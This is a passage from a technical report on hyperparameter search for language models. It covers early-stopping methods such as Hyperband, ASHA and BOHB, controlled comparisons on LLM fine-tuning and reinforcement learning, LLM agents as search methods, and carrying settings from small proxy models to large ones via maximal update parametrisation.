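Successive halving leaves one decision to the developer: whether to start many settings on tiny budgets or a few on larger ones. The right answer depends on how soon the final order becomes visible, which nobody knows beforehand. Hyperband avoids the choice by running successive halving several times with different starting budgets. Li and colleagues call each of these a bracket:

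| Starting settings | Starting budget | Rounds | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 5 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 4 | 324 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 | 324 |
| 5 | 81 | 1 | 405 |
| 128 in total | | | 1,701 |

One pass costs 21 full-run equivalents, about four times as much as the most aggressive bracket alone. (These are the figures in the paper's table. Its general formula starts 34, 15 and 8 settings in the middle brackets, which makes 143 settings and 23.5 full-run equivalents.)

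The last bracket is ordinary random search with five complete runs, so Hyperband still makes some progress even if early results are useless. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), which works through the same example, describes the brackets as a hedge against not knowing how early and late performance are related. In most of Li and colleagues' experiments, however, the most aggressive bracket would have done better on its own.

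### Removing the wait

Successive halving also wastes time when many machines share the work. It can't pick the best third of a round until every trial in the round has finished, so one slow trial delays the rest. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two workers, one of which sits idle while the other finishes the round.

Asynchronous successive halving, or ASHA, removes the wait. Whenever a worker becomes free, ASHA looks for a setting that ranks in the top third of those that have finished the same round so far, and promotes it at once. If there is none, the worker starts a new random setting in the bottom round. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, work through an example with nine settings and budgets of 1, 3 and 9 units. A single machine would need as long as three complete runs to finish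 it. With nine machines, ASHA can return a fully trained model in:

1/9 + 3/9 + 9/9 = 13/9 of a full run

If trials resume from checkpoints, it takes exactly as long as one full run.

ASHA promotes some settings wrongly, because a setting can be in the top third of the early finishers but fall out of the top third as more settings finish. In the ASHA paper, Li and colleagues estimate that about √n of the n settings in the bottom round move up by mistake. That is about 9 of 81 settings (11%), but only about 100 of 10,000 (1%).

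ASHA mainly saves time, since its trials use no less compute than those of ordinary successive halving. It can reduce GPU-hours if the developer would otherwise have paid for idle chips, but this doesn't reduce FLOP, because idle chips perform none. ASHA keeps starting trials of new settings as long as machines are available, so the number of trials depends on how long the developer lets it run.

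### Combining models with early stopping

Hyperband and ASHA choose their settings at random. BOHB, from Falkner and colleagues, keeps Hyperband's schedule of budgets but uses a Bayesian model to pick most of the settings. The model estimates one distribution for good settings and another for bad ones, and BOHB favours candidates that are much more likely under the first than the second, which is equivalent to maximising expected improvement.

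BOHB collects results separately for each budget and fits its model to those from the largest budget that has enough, so results from longer runs eventually replace misleading ones from short runs. BOHB also picks a fixed fraction of settings at random, which limits the slowdown if the model is wrong. In the worst case, it is slower than random search by a factor equal to the number of brackets divided by that fraction. With five brackets and a third of the settings chosen at random, it would be at most 15 times slower.

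The model doesn't change the cost of a bracket. It saves compute if better candidates mean that the developer needs fewer brackets.

Freeze-thaw methods keep unfinished trials on hold and use their learning curves to predict where each would end up. They then resume the most promising one. Suppose two trials have these losses at three equally spaced checks:

| Trial | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Predicted final loss |
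|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.20 | 2.80 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| B | 2.70 | 2.60 | 2.55 | 2.50 |

Each improvement is half the previous one. If that pattern continues, A will improve by another 0.20 and B by another 0.05. Successive halving would rank B above A at the third check, while a freeze-thaw method would resume A.

The prediction is only as accurate as the assumed shape of the curve. Chen and colleagues criticise freeze-thaw methods for assuming that performance keeps improving. In their own fine-tuning of language models, a poor mix of training data made performance fall as training went on.

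Their alternative is to use part of the budget for complete runs and train a neural network on them to predict final performance from the first part of a run. In their example, a budget of 50,000 training steps allows 50 complete runs of 1,000 steps. If the developer used 20 of those runs to train the predictor, the remaining 30,000 steps would allow 300 trials of 100 steps. The search would then include 320 trials instead of 50 with the same compute.

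### When early rankings are wrong

All these methods assume that results from small-budget trials help predict the results of complete ones. Successive halving, Hyperband and ASHA need the trials' ranking to stay the same at full budget, while freeze-thaw methods can tolerate a change in ranking if they predict it correctly. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) warns that BOHB may be slower than ordinary Bayesian optimisation if small-budget results aren't representative.

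*Frozen Layers* (Carstensen, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) assumes that if one setting beats another in a full run, it should also do so with high probability in a reduced run, which uses less compute. This probability should rise as the reduced run gets closer to the full one. The paper measures the agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. In a language model with 14 million parameters, the correlation was close to 1 between training the whole model and training only about 40% of its layers for the same number of steps. Because the model is tiny, this is weak evidence about large ones.

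A search can discard the best setting even when early and final rankings are highly correlated. Suppose that after one unit of training, 81 settings are in their final order, except that the best one is in 28th place. The rank correlation is 0.99, because each of the other 80 is at most one place from its final rank, but a search that keeps the top 27 discards the best setting in the first round. This may do little harm, since the second-best setting survives. The problem is more serious when a whole group of good settings performs poorly early on.

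Learning-rate schedules can cause this. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps the parameters bouncing around, and much of its benefit shows only once the rate comes down. The following is a constructed example, not a measurement. Suppose the loss is:

loss = 2 + 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × S) + 0.2 × current learning rate

S is the learning rate added up over all the units trained so far, with rates measured relative to a baseline. The second term falls as training progresses, and the third is the penalty for steps too large for training to settle. The full run lasts 81 units. The learning rate stays constant for the first 54 and then falls steadily to zero.

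| Units trained | Loss with rate 1 | Loss with rate 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.11 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 3.13 |
| 9 | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| 27 | 2.47 | 2.71 |
| 81 | 2.13 | 2.05 |

The higher rate gives the better final model but does worse at every earlier check. If at least 27 of the 81 settings behave like the lower rate, successive halving discards the higher one after one unit. The search still uses only 405 units, saving 94% of the compute, but it picks the wrong setting. Hyperband would offer limited protection, because only five of its 128 settings get a complete run without first having to survive earlier cuts.

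The remedy is to give every trial a complete learning-rate schedule, scaled to the trial's length. In this example, the higher rate then has the lower loss from the start, at 2.80 against 2.92 after one unit. But a trial whose learning rate has fallen to zero can't simply resume, so survivors have to start again and the search uses 405 units instead of 297. If the developer saves a checkpoint just before the rate starts to fall, survivors can resume from there, and the total is 333 units, the equivalent of 4.1 full runs.

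Even short runs that complete their schedules can give misleading results, because the best values of some hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, depend on the length of the run. In the Hyperband paper, Li and colleagues recommend redefining such hyperparameters, where possible, so that the best value is the same for short and long runs. Developers who tune on small models face a similar problem, because the best value can also change with model size.

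### More trials for less compute

Early stopping breaks the link between the number of trials and the cost of a search:

| Search | Settings tried | Full-run equivalents | Chance of trying one of the best 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, five complete runs | 5 | 5 | 23% |
| Random, 59 complete runs | 59 | 59 | 95% |
| Successive halving, restarting | 81 | 5 | 98% |
| Successive halving, resuming | 81 | 3.7 | 98% |
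| Hyperband, one pass | 128 | 21 | 99.9% |

A developer that switches from 59 random trials to successive halving starts 81 trials, or 37% more, but uses 92% less compute. Compared with the same random search, one pass of Hyperband more than doubles the number of trials and uses 64% less compute. The number of runs in a log could rise even further, because a setting that survives a round may appear as a new run when it restarts. The 81 settings in successive halving would then produce 121 log entries.

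Falkner and colleagues report enough detail to make the same comparison for a real search. They used BOHB to tune an image classifier with budgets of 22, 66, 200 and 600 passes through the data. The longest runs took about 7 hours on two GPUs, and the whole search took 33 GPU-days, as much compute as about 57 of the longest runs. Their formula for the size of each bracket implies that the search tried 196 settings. Random search could have trained 59 settings to completion with slightly more compute.

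In Bayesian optimisation without early stopping, every trial is a complete run, so fewer trials mean less compute. A falling run count could therefore mean that a developer has adopted Bayesian optimisation, while a rising one could mean that it has adopted early stopping. Either could accompany a large reduction in compute, and either could also result from a change in how many models the developer is working on.

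The 92% saving is also a poor estimate of what a real developer would gain. If search takes a fifth of experiment compute, as in the earlier example, cutting search compute by 92% frees only 18% of experiment compute. Few developers of large models would start from 59 full-size runs. Most already search with small models and short runs, so early stopping would save them less.

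## Controlled tests of search methods

On paper, early stopping and Bayesian optimisation save a lot of compute. Researchers test how much they save in practice by giving several methods the same budget and comparing the models they find. They often summarise the result as a speed-up:

speed-up = compute the baseline needs to reach a score ÷ compute the new method needs to reach it

A speed-up of 2 saves half the compute, and a speed-up of 10 saves 90%.

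Early tests reported large gains. The Hyperband paper reported speed-ups of more than ten times over Bayesian optimisation, and the BOHB paper gave an example in which BOHB was 55 times as fast as random search. In the 2020 Black-Box Optimization Challenge, the best entries matched random search with less than a hundredth as many trials. Most of these tests tuned small neural networks or simpler models, for which a complete run took little compute. Tests on language models have found much smaller gains.

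### Mixing training data

Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixture Optimization*, searched for the best proportions of five kinds of text for training a model with 1 billion parameters. The search problem is the same as for hyperparameters, although a data mixture isn't a hyperparameter in the narrow sense. Their method, a form of Bayesian optimisation, chooses each trial's mixture, model size and length together. It picks the trial with the largest expected improvement per unit of compute, so it can test a mixture on a model with 20 million parameters before trying it on a larger one.

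They compared it with random search and with a version of Hyperband that uses a surrogate model to choose mixtures. This version of Hyperband could stop trials early but had to run all of them on the 1-billion-parameter model. Random search had to run every trial to completion on a model of that size.

Training a new model for every trial would have cost too much, so the researchers built a simulator. They trained 472 models with random mixtures, 68 of them at the full size, and fitted a small neural network that predicts a model's results from its mixture, size and training length. The search methods then queried this network instead of training new models. Over five repeats, the new method found the best mixture 2.6 times as fast as Hyperband and 3.3 times as fast as random search when the goal was accuracy on benchmarks. When the goal was low loss, it was more than 2.7 times as fast as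 the other methods.

Much of the speed-up probably comes from the small models, which Hyperband wasn't allowed to use. A fairer baseline would have searched on small models and used the best mixture to train the large one. Many developers, including the Olmo 3 team, already do this, so they would save less than the 2.6-fold speed-up suggests. Random search was also a weak baseline, because its budget of six complete runs let it try only six mixtures.

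The simulator may make all the methods look better than they would in real training, because it always gives the same result for a given mixture, while real runs vary. It did predict held-out runs well, with an R² of at least 0.95 (1 would be perfect).

The 472 runs also provide more direct evidence for early stopping. With equal compute, Yen and colleagues predicted final losses better from 32 runs stopped at about 43% of their length than from 16 complete runs (R² of 0.82 versus 0.69).

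### Fine-tuning with a budget of 50 runs

Chen and colleagues tested JoBS, their method for predicting final performance from the first part of a run, against stronger baselines. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and searched over 19 settings. Nine were the proportions of different data sets, and the other ten controlled LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters.

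Every method had a budget of compute equal to 50 complete runs. JoBS used 30 complete runs to train its predictor, then tried 200 more settings for a tenth of a run each. The other methods were ordinary Bayesian optimisation and two multi-fidelity Bayesian methods that could choose between complete runs and runs a tenth as long. JoBS found the best model on all six benchmarks in this comparison. It also did best when the training mix excluded the target benchmark's own data.

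Chen and colleagues think the multi-fidelity methods did worse because each used a single Gaussian process to model both short and complete runs. They argue that a Gaussian process is often too simple to capture how early scores relate to final ones, and that the neural network in JoBS does this better. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it separately, because JoBS also differs from those methods in fixing the number of complete runs in advance.

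The tests measure the best score at each budget, not a speed-up, and the size of the lead varies a lot. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, JoBS scored 86.0%, compared with 75.2% for the best combination of separate methods for choosing data and model settings. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, JoBS scored 72.1%, below the 74.7% of one such combination. JoBS's own scores changed in another comparison in the same paper, rising to 76.2% on TriviaQA and falling from 74.4% to 69.5% on the MMLU knowledge test. Several of its leads over other methods are no larger than these changes.

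On the paper's largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, JoBS scored 0.88 and the two alternatives scored 0.86 and 0.82, but neither alternative was a Bayesian search.

### Reinforcement learning with cheaper trials

Trials are especially slow in reinforcement learning because the model has to generate so much text. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested JF-HPO, a method that runs most trials on a small model related to the target model, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. It also stops a trial if the reward falls sharply or the model drifts too fast from its starting point, and resumes promising trials from checkpoints.

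JF-HPO, BOHB and random search each had 48 hours to tune six settings, including the learning rate. The trial counts below come from dividing 48 hours by the average time per trial on GSM8K, and the scores are averages over four benchmarks:

| Target model | Method | Hours per trial | Trials in 48 hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Random search | 8.80 | about 5 | 77.6% |
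| Qwen-2.5 7B | BOHB | 2.20 | about 22 | 78.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | JF-HPO | 0.59 | about 81 | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Random search | 5.38 | about 9 | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | BOHB | 1.80 | about 27 | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | JF-HPO | 0.59 | about 81 | 73.0% |

The paper's headline speed-up of up to 14.9 times (8.80 hours divided by 0.59) compares the time per trial, not the time needed to reach a given score. On Qwen, JF-HPO ran 15 times as many trials as random search, but its average score was only 2.1 points higher. Its trials were 3.7 times as fast as BOHB's, and it finished 1.5 points ahead.

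Differences this small could be noise. The main comparison gives single scores without error bars. BOHB's settings for Qwen did worse on GSM8K than the default settings it was supposed to improve. BOHB also beat JF-HPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, 70.3% to 68.2%.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested JF-HPO on GSM8K with its parts removed one at a time. Removing the small model reduced accuracy the least, from 88.2% to 86.9%. Removing checkpoints reduced it to 84.8%, about the same as random search. The small model processes text about 17 times as fast as the 7-billion-parameter target model, but a trial on it seems to be worth much less than a trial on the target.

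The paper also claims improvements of 5.8% to 111.6% over a set of recommended settings. On the four benchmarks, that range is for Llama alone. The recommended settings were poor for Llama, and a search looks much more valuable when it replaces a bad default. For Qwen-3 14B, the largest model tested, the gains were only 1.7% to 2.3%, and that comparison did not include BOHB or random search.

### Preference tuning, repeated 25 times

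*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of standard methods. It covers direct preference optimisation, a stage of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The search covered only two settings: the learning rate and β, which controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point.

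A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the best combination of these settings would beat one trained with the worst in about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons between their answers. The worst combinations left the model worse than it was before this stage.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a grid of settings and saved checkpoints during training. They then fitted four simulators to the results: a Gaussian process and three that averaged the results from the one, three or five nearest settings on the grid. They ran each of five search methods 25 times on every simulator. Random search, TPE and CQR ran every trial to the end, while ASHA and BOHB could stop trials early. TPE is the kind of Bayesian model that BOHB uses, and CQR predicts a range of likely scores for each setting.

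The larger budget was equivalent to about 16 complete runs. The table gives each method's gain over random search in standard deviations, averaged over four chat benchmarks and five model sizes. A dagger marks gains whose 95% interval excludes zero:

| Method | Gaussian process | 1 neighbour | 3 neighbours | 5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.05† | 0.04 | 0.06† | 0.09† |
| CQR | 0.08† | 0.09† | 0.11† | 0.16† |
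| ASHA | 0.08† | 0.01 | 0.04† | 0.02 |
| BOHB | 0.10† | 0.03 | 0.05† | 0.06† |

All the methods beat random search on average, but only slightly. CQR was the only one with a clear gain on all four simulators, even though it never stopped a trial early. BOHB came first on the Gaussian process simulator but behind CQR on the other three, so the ranking depends partly on how the researchers interpolated between real runs.

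Early stopping had little room to help here because ASHA and BOHB could not stop a trial before step 400, so even the worst setting used about a fifth of a full run. With only two hyperparameters, random search also covers the space fairly well.

With the smaller budget, about two complete runs, no method did detectably better than random search. Adaptive methods start with some random trials to learn from, and the compute usually ran out before those trials were finished. This is a problem for using adaptive methods at very large scale, where even two complete runs would be a lot of compute for a search.

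Early results were also less reliable for the largest model. About 30% of the way through training, the correlation between early and final rankings was between 0.85 and 0.90 for models of up to 4 billion parameters, 0.76 at 8 billion and 0.63 at 14 billion. Five sizes from one model family don't establish a trend, but if the decline continued, early stopping would discard more good settings in the largest runs, where it could save the most.

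The budgets don't include the compute used for evaluation. Mahadik and colleagues used about 8,450 GPU-hours on the preference-tuning runs and another 3,400 on evaluating them, including checkpoints. Methods that stop trials early have to evaluate more often, so they would probably look slightly worse if the budgets included evaluation.

### Agents as search methods

A language model can also run the search by reading the results so far and proposing the next experiment. It starts with some information about training, while a method such as TPE starts with only the ranges it receives.

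In Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a language model with about 50 million parameters, trains the model briefly and checks the result. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine search methods on this task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one chip, in five-minute trials, and the researchers repeated every search three times.

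Most methods chose values for 14 settings within fixed ranges, but one agent could change anything in the code. The researchers also built a hybrid called Centaur around CMA-ES, a classical method that draws settings from a normal distribution and gradually shifts the distribution towards the settings that gave the best results. On 30% of trials, Centaur shows a language model the current distribution and lets it override the proposed settings.

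Lower scores are better in this table, and the starting settings scored about 0.991:

| Method | Language model | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent editing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC, a Bayesian method | none | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 | 16% |
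| Agent editing code | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent choosing 14 settings | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9904 | 1% |

Within the fixed ranges, the agent barely improved on the starting settings and did worse than random search. It had almost no memory failures, but only because it kept trying settings close to the ones it already had. The agent that edited code did better, but when it used the Qwen model, the classical methods reached a similar score about four times as fast.

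With Claude Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent essentially tied with TPE. It scored 0.0002 worse, but both methods' results varied by about 0.002 to 0.003 between repeats. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that scaling up the language model doesn't let an agent overtake the best classical methods. Three repeats on one task only weakly support this conclusion, especially since the agent improved so much with a better model. Developers have also released stronger models since the study came out in March 2026.

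The evidence for the hybrid is slightly stronger. Centaur with Opus beat TPE by 0.0029, which is more than the usual variation between repeats. The language model helped most when it controlled only some of the trials. When Qwen3.5 27B controlled 80% of them instead of 30%, the score worsened to 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone.

The comparison doesn't count the compute used by the language models. For Qwen3.5 27B, the uncounted FLOP are probably a small share of a trial's total. Writing the longest allowed answer takes about 2 × (27 × 10^9) × 16,384 ≈ 9 × 10^14 FLOP, around 1% of what a five-minute trial would use at 30% utilisation. Reading the code and earlier results adds somewhat more. The share would be smaller for longer trials.

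### Agents with a wider choice of experiments

Agents look better in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), which analyses 10,469 experiments that Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days. The task was to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The agents chose among six existing models for processing the video, five ways of combining information over time, and many training settings.

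Differences in architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance, and hyperparameters explained the other 6%. The agents settled on a strong combination that, according to Li, no human had proposed. After 50 experiments, their best model had an average precision (a measure of detection accuracy) of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

That comparison heavily favours the agents, because Li starts counting after the last of several bug fixes. By then the agents had already run about 7,500 experiments, while random search started from scratch. Li also tested random search and TPE on the configurations that the agents had produced after the fixes, and both found good ones sooner than the agents had. This doesn't show that random search and TPE are better either, because the agents had already found the promising configurations for them. The scores also don't match the paper's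 own list of the best configurations, where the top score is 0.9245.

The 94% also depends on which options were available. One of the video models never scored above 0.556, and including options that bad makes architecture look more important. If an engineer had already ruled them out, hyperparameters would explain a larger share of the remaining variation.

Still, the two studies are compatible. Ferreira and colleagues mostly tested the search for good values for a fixed list of settings, where classical methods do well, while Li's agents chose between different kinds of model, where general knowledge helps more. If that pattern holds, agents may save more compute on ablations and architecture experiments than on hyperparameter search itself.

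### Why speed-ups are hard to compare

A search method's speed-up over random search depends on the target score. Suppose a new method needs 20 trials to find a setting in the best 5% and 30 trials to find one in the best 1%. Random search needs 59 and 299 trials to do the same with 95% confidence. The new method is about 3 times as fast for the easier target and about 10 times as fast for the harder one.

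The measured speedup depends just as much on the baseline. If an existing Bayesian method needs 25 and 40 trials to reach those targets, the new method is only about 1.3 times as fast in both cases. A paper that compares its method only with random search can report a tenfold speedup, even though a developer who already uses Bayesian optimisation would get a speedup of about 1.3 times.

The search space matters because wide ranges contain more bad settings. If an engineer narrows the ranges until a quarter of the settings are good enough, random search needs only 11 trials, and no other method can be more than 11 times as fast. In the autoresearch study, 56% of random search's trials ran out of memory. Part of TPE's advantage came from learning which models fit in the chip's memory, which an engineer could have worked out in advance.

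The measure a search optimises can matter more than the search method. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the settings with the lowest validation loss, the resulting models were on average 62% of the way from the best to the worst on chat benchmarks. A faster way to minimise this loss would only reach the same poor settings sooner. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for chat was a fifth of the best one for fixed tests such as maths and science questions, so a developer who cares about both has to compromise or search twice.

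### The distance to frontier scale

The language-model studies used small models and budgets that allowed several complete runs:

| Study | Largest model in the main comparison of search methods | Largest model tested at all | Budget in complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, simulated | 1 billion | about 6 |
| JoBS | 8 billion | 32 billion | 50 |
| JF-HPO | 8 billion | 14 billion | about 5 to 9 |
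| Mahadik and colleagues | 14 billion, simulated | 14 billion | about 2 or 16 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 50 million | 50 million | about 290 |

Only two of the five studies tested pretraining from scratch. The largest of these pretraining runs, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, took about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took roughly 4 million times as much. The other three studies tuned stages of post-training on models that others had pretrained.

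Like the models, the search budgets in these studies are far from frontier practice. JoBS needs 30 complete training runs before its search properly begins, which would cost about $15 billion at Epoch AI's estimated cost for Grok 4. Frontier developers can't search this way, so they wouldn't get the compute savings these studies measure, which are relative to random or Bayesian search on the target model. The saving that matters to them is relative to their current practice of tuning small models and extrapolating, which none of the five studies uses as a baseline.

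Testing a new search method directly on a frontier model would be extremely expensive. The developer would have to tune the model with both its usual method and the new one, then train it in full with each set of settings to check that the cheaper search had found equally good ones. The second full training run would probably cost far more than the search could save. The developer could compare the methods on smaller models instead, but would have to assume that the result holds at full size.

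## Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Frontier developers can't afford to test many settings on a full-size model. Instead, they test them on a small one, called a proxy model, use the results to choose settings for the large model, and then train the large model once.

### What a proxy saves

The saving depends on how small each trial is. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model with about 1/32 of the parameters, trained on 1/32 of the tokens, uses a thousandth of the compute. For Olmo 3 32B, that means 1 billion parameters and roughly 176 billion tokens. The table prices the 59 random trials that give a 95% chance of trying one of the best 5% of settings:

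| Compute per trial, relative to the final run | Cost of 59 trials | Olmo 3 32B pretraining | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 59 runs | $115 million | $29 billion |
| One tenth | 5.9 runs | $11.5 million | $2.9 billion |
| One hundredth | 59% of a run | $1.2 million | $290 million |
| One thousandth | 5.9% of a run | $115,000 | $29 million |

These figures assume the same price per FLOP at every model size. Small models usually use less of a chip's capacity, so the real cost would be somewhat higher.

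Halving the number of trials halves the compute used for search, while a proxy that needs a tenth of the compute per trial cuts it by 90%. If the proxy is small enough, a better search method can save little more. In the hypothetical budget at the start, search and the final run each used 20 of the 100 units. If each of 59 trials used a thousandth of the final run's compute, search would take about 1.2 units, and halving the number of trials would save 0.6% of research compute.

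All of this depends on the small model having the same best settings as the large one, and normally it doesn't.

### Why the best learning rate shifts with width

A model's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Each number in the next layer is a weighted sum over that list, so in a model of width n, each sum has n terms.

Before training, the parameters are random, so the positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as the square root of n. The standard setup draws the initial parameters with a variance of 1/n, which keeps the sum about the same size at any width.

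The updates don't cancel in this way, because training moves all the parameters in directions that work together to lower the loss. Their combined effect grows with n itself. Under Adam, a widely used method for turning error signals into updates, each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the width. For inputs of about size 1:

change in a hidden layer's output per step ≈ learning rate × width

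With a learning rate of 0.001, each step changes the output by about 0.26 at width 256 and 4.1 at width 4,096. Because this change is 16 times as large in the wider model, that model needs a lower learning rate to stay stable. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best learning rate for a small image classifier shifted roughly tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 8,192.

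Lowering the learning rate for the whole model only partly fixes this. The model looks up each token's initial list of numbers in a table, without summing over the width, so updates to that table don't grow with width. A rate low enough for the hidden layers would leave the table almost untrained.

Maximal update parametrisation, the method that Yang and colleagues used, has separate rules for different kinds of parameter. If the target model is m times as wide as the proxy, the rules for Adam are:

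| Parameters | Initial variance: standard | Initial variance: maximal update | Learning rate: standard | Learning rate: maximal update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token table and biases | same | same | same | same |
| Hidden layers | ÷ m | ÷ m | same | ÷ m |
| Output layer | ÷ m | ÷ m² | same | ÷ m |

Attention scores, which determine how much one token draws on another, need a similar change. Each score is a sum of d terms. The standard setup divides it by the square root of d, which is right while the terms are uncorrelated. Training makes them correlated, so maximal update parametrisation divides by d.

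With these changes, a training step alters each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. The developer finds the best overall learning rate on the proxy and uses it for the large model, adjusting it for each layer according to the rules. The best learning-rate schedule, momentum and initial scale also stay roughly the same. Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, don't transfer well because they depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size.

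Theory doesn't fully explain why carrying settings over from a small proxy model is useful. The proxy has to be wide enough that its best settings would barely change with further width, yet narrow enough to be much worse and cheaper than the target model. Yang and colleagues found such widths in their experiments but left open why they exist.

### Tuning a model for 7% of its pretraining cost

Their largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The proxy had 40 million parameters and a width of 256. They ran 350 random trials on 4 billion tokens each and 117 on 16 billion, while the target trained on 300 billion:

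40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

The paper reports that the search used about 7% as much compute as the final run. The total was this low despite the 467 trials because each one used between a 3,000th and a 13,000th of the final run's compute. About a fifth of the trials diverged, and finding those bad settings at full size would have taken far more compute.

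The tuned model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model retrained with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests. But the two 6.7-billion-parameter models differed in other ways. The retrained one used an older form of attention by mistake, and the tuned one kept diverging until the team switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic. The 7% is still a sound estimate of the compute the search used, but these differences make it impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the tuning.

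A smaller experiment on machine translation gives cleaner evidence, because Yang and colleagues repeated the whole search 25 times. The same compute allowed either 5 trials on the 40-million-parameter target model or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. The median translation score was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 without it. The lower quartile differed more, at 35.27 and 33.62, so the proxy mostly protected against an unlucky search. Copying settings from an ordinary small model without the rescaling made training diverge.

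Both searches chose their trials at random, so the gain came entirely from the proxy. With equal numbers of trials, tuning the target directly did slightly better, but tuning the proxy gave better results overall because each trial took less compute, which allowed many more trials.

A developer could in principle keep the same proxy as its models grow. The 467 GPT-3 trials took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a 600,000th of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Tuning would then take negligible compute, but the developer would be relying on the rules across a far larger gap than the 16-fold difference in width tested with GPT-3.

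### Depth, batch size and training length

Large models also have more layers than their proxies and train for longer, on larger batches. Yang and colleagues found that settings generally carried over across these differences too, but their evidence was only experimental, and even in those experiments the best initial scale shifted with depth.

Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found that under maximal update parametrisation, the best learning rate and the best initial scale both changed with the number of layers. Deeper models trained with the best settings for a two-layer model didn't consistently improve. Their method, CompleteP, extends the parametrisation by shrinking each layer's contribution in proportion to the number of layers, so that the layers' combined effect doesn't grow too large.

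At Apple, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, added rules for batch size and training length. For a fourfold increase in each dimension, with everything else unchanged, the learning rate changes as follows:

| Fourfold increase in | Change in learning rate |
|---|---|
| Width | ÷ 4 for hidden and output layers |
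| Depth | none, if each layer's contribution is divided by 4 |
| Batch size | × 2 |
| Training tokens | ÷ 2 |

The best learning rate did not transfer without the adjustments for batch size and training length. This casts some doubt on the GPT-3 result, where Yang and colleagues judged that the best settings were similar in trials on 4 and 16 billion tokens. Under the rule, the best rate should halve between those lengths. A shift that small would be easy to miss in a random search over a thousandfold range of learning rates.

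The Apple team tuned each type of component separately in a model with 50 million parameters, trained on 1.6 billion tokens, and carried the settings to a run with about 600 times the compute. On the small model, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separately tuned ones. On the large model, the speed-up fell to 1.32 times, so a developer that expected the full small-scale gain would have overestimated the benefit.

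A 1.32-fold speed-up saves 24% of the large run's compute, which is enough for about 145 trials on the small model. A search over so many settings could easily need more trials than that, in which case the developer would have to reuse the result or train a larger model to save compute overall. Random search was very inefficient because training diverged abruptly once settings passed certain thresholds, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues used an evolutionary method that made small changes to good settings.

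Developers can easily get these rules wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that CompleteP scales one small constant in Adam incorrectly, and this error alone made some of their checks fail. They also disagree with Dey and colleagues about whether a weaker depth correction works.

*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses a different recipe. It keeps the overall learning rate fixed across widths and increases the batch size with the square root of width, so a model four times as wide gets batches twice as large. Under the Apple rules, the overall rate should stay fixed in that case only if the number of training tokens also doubles.

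### Fitting a formula instead

Developers can also leave the model's setup alone, measure the best settings at many small sizes and fit a formula to them. *Predictable Scale* does this for the learning rate and the batch size. Its formula, called the Step Law, is:

best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

best batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

N is the number of parameters, leaving out the token table, and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 1.07 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, this gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and batches of about 1.1 million tokens. (One passage in the paper states that the best learning rate rises with model size. The negative exponent means that it falls, so the passage is probably a slip.)

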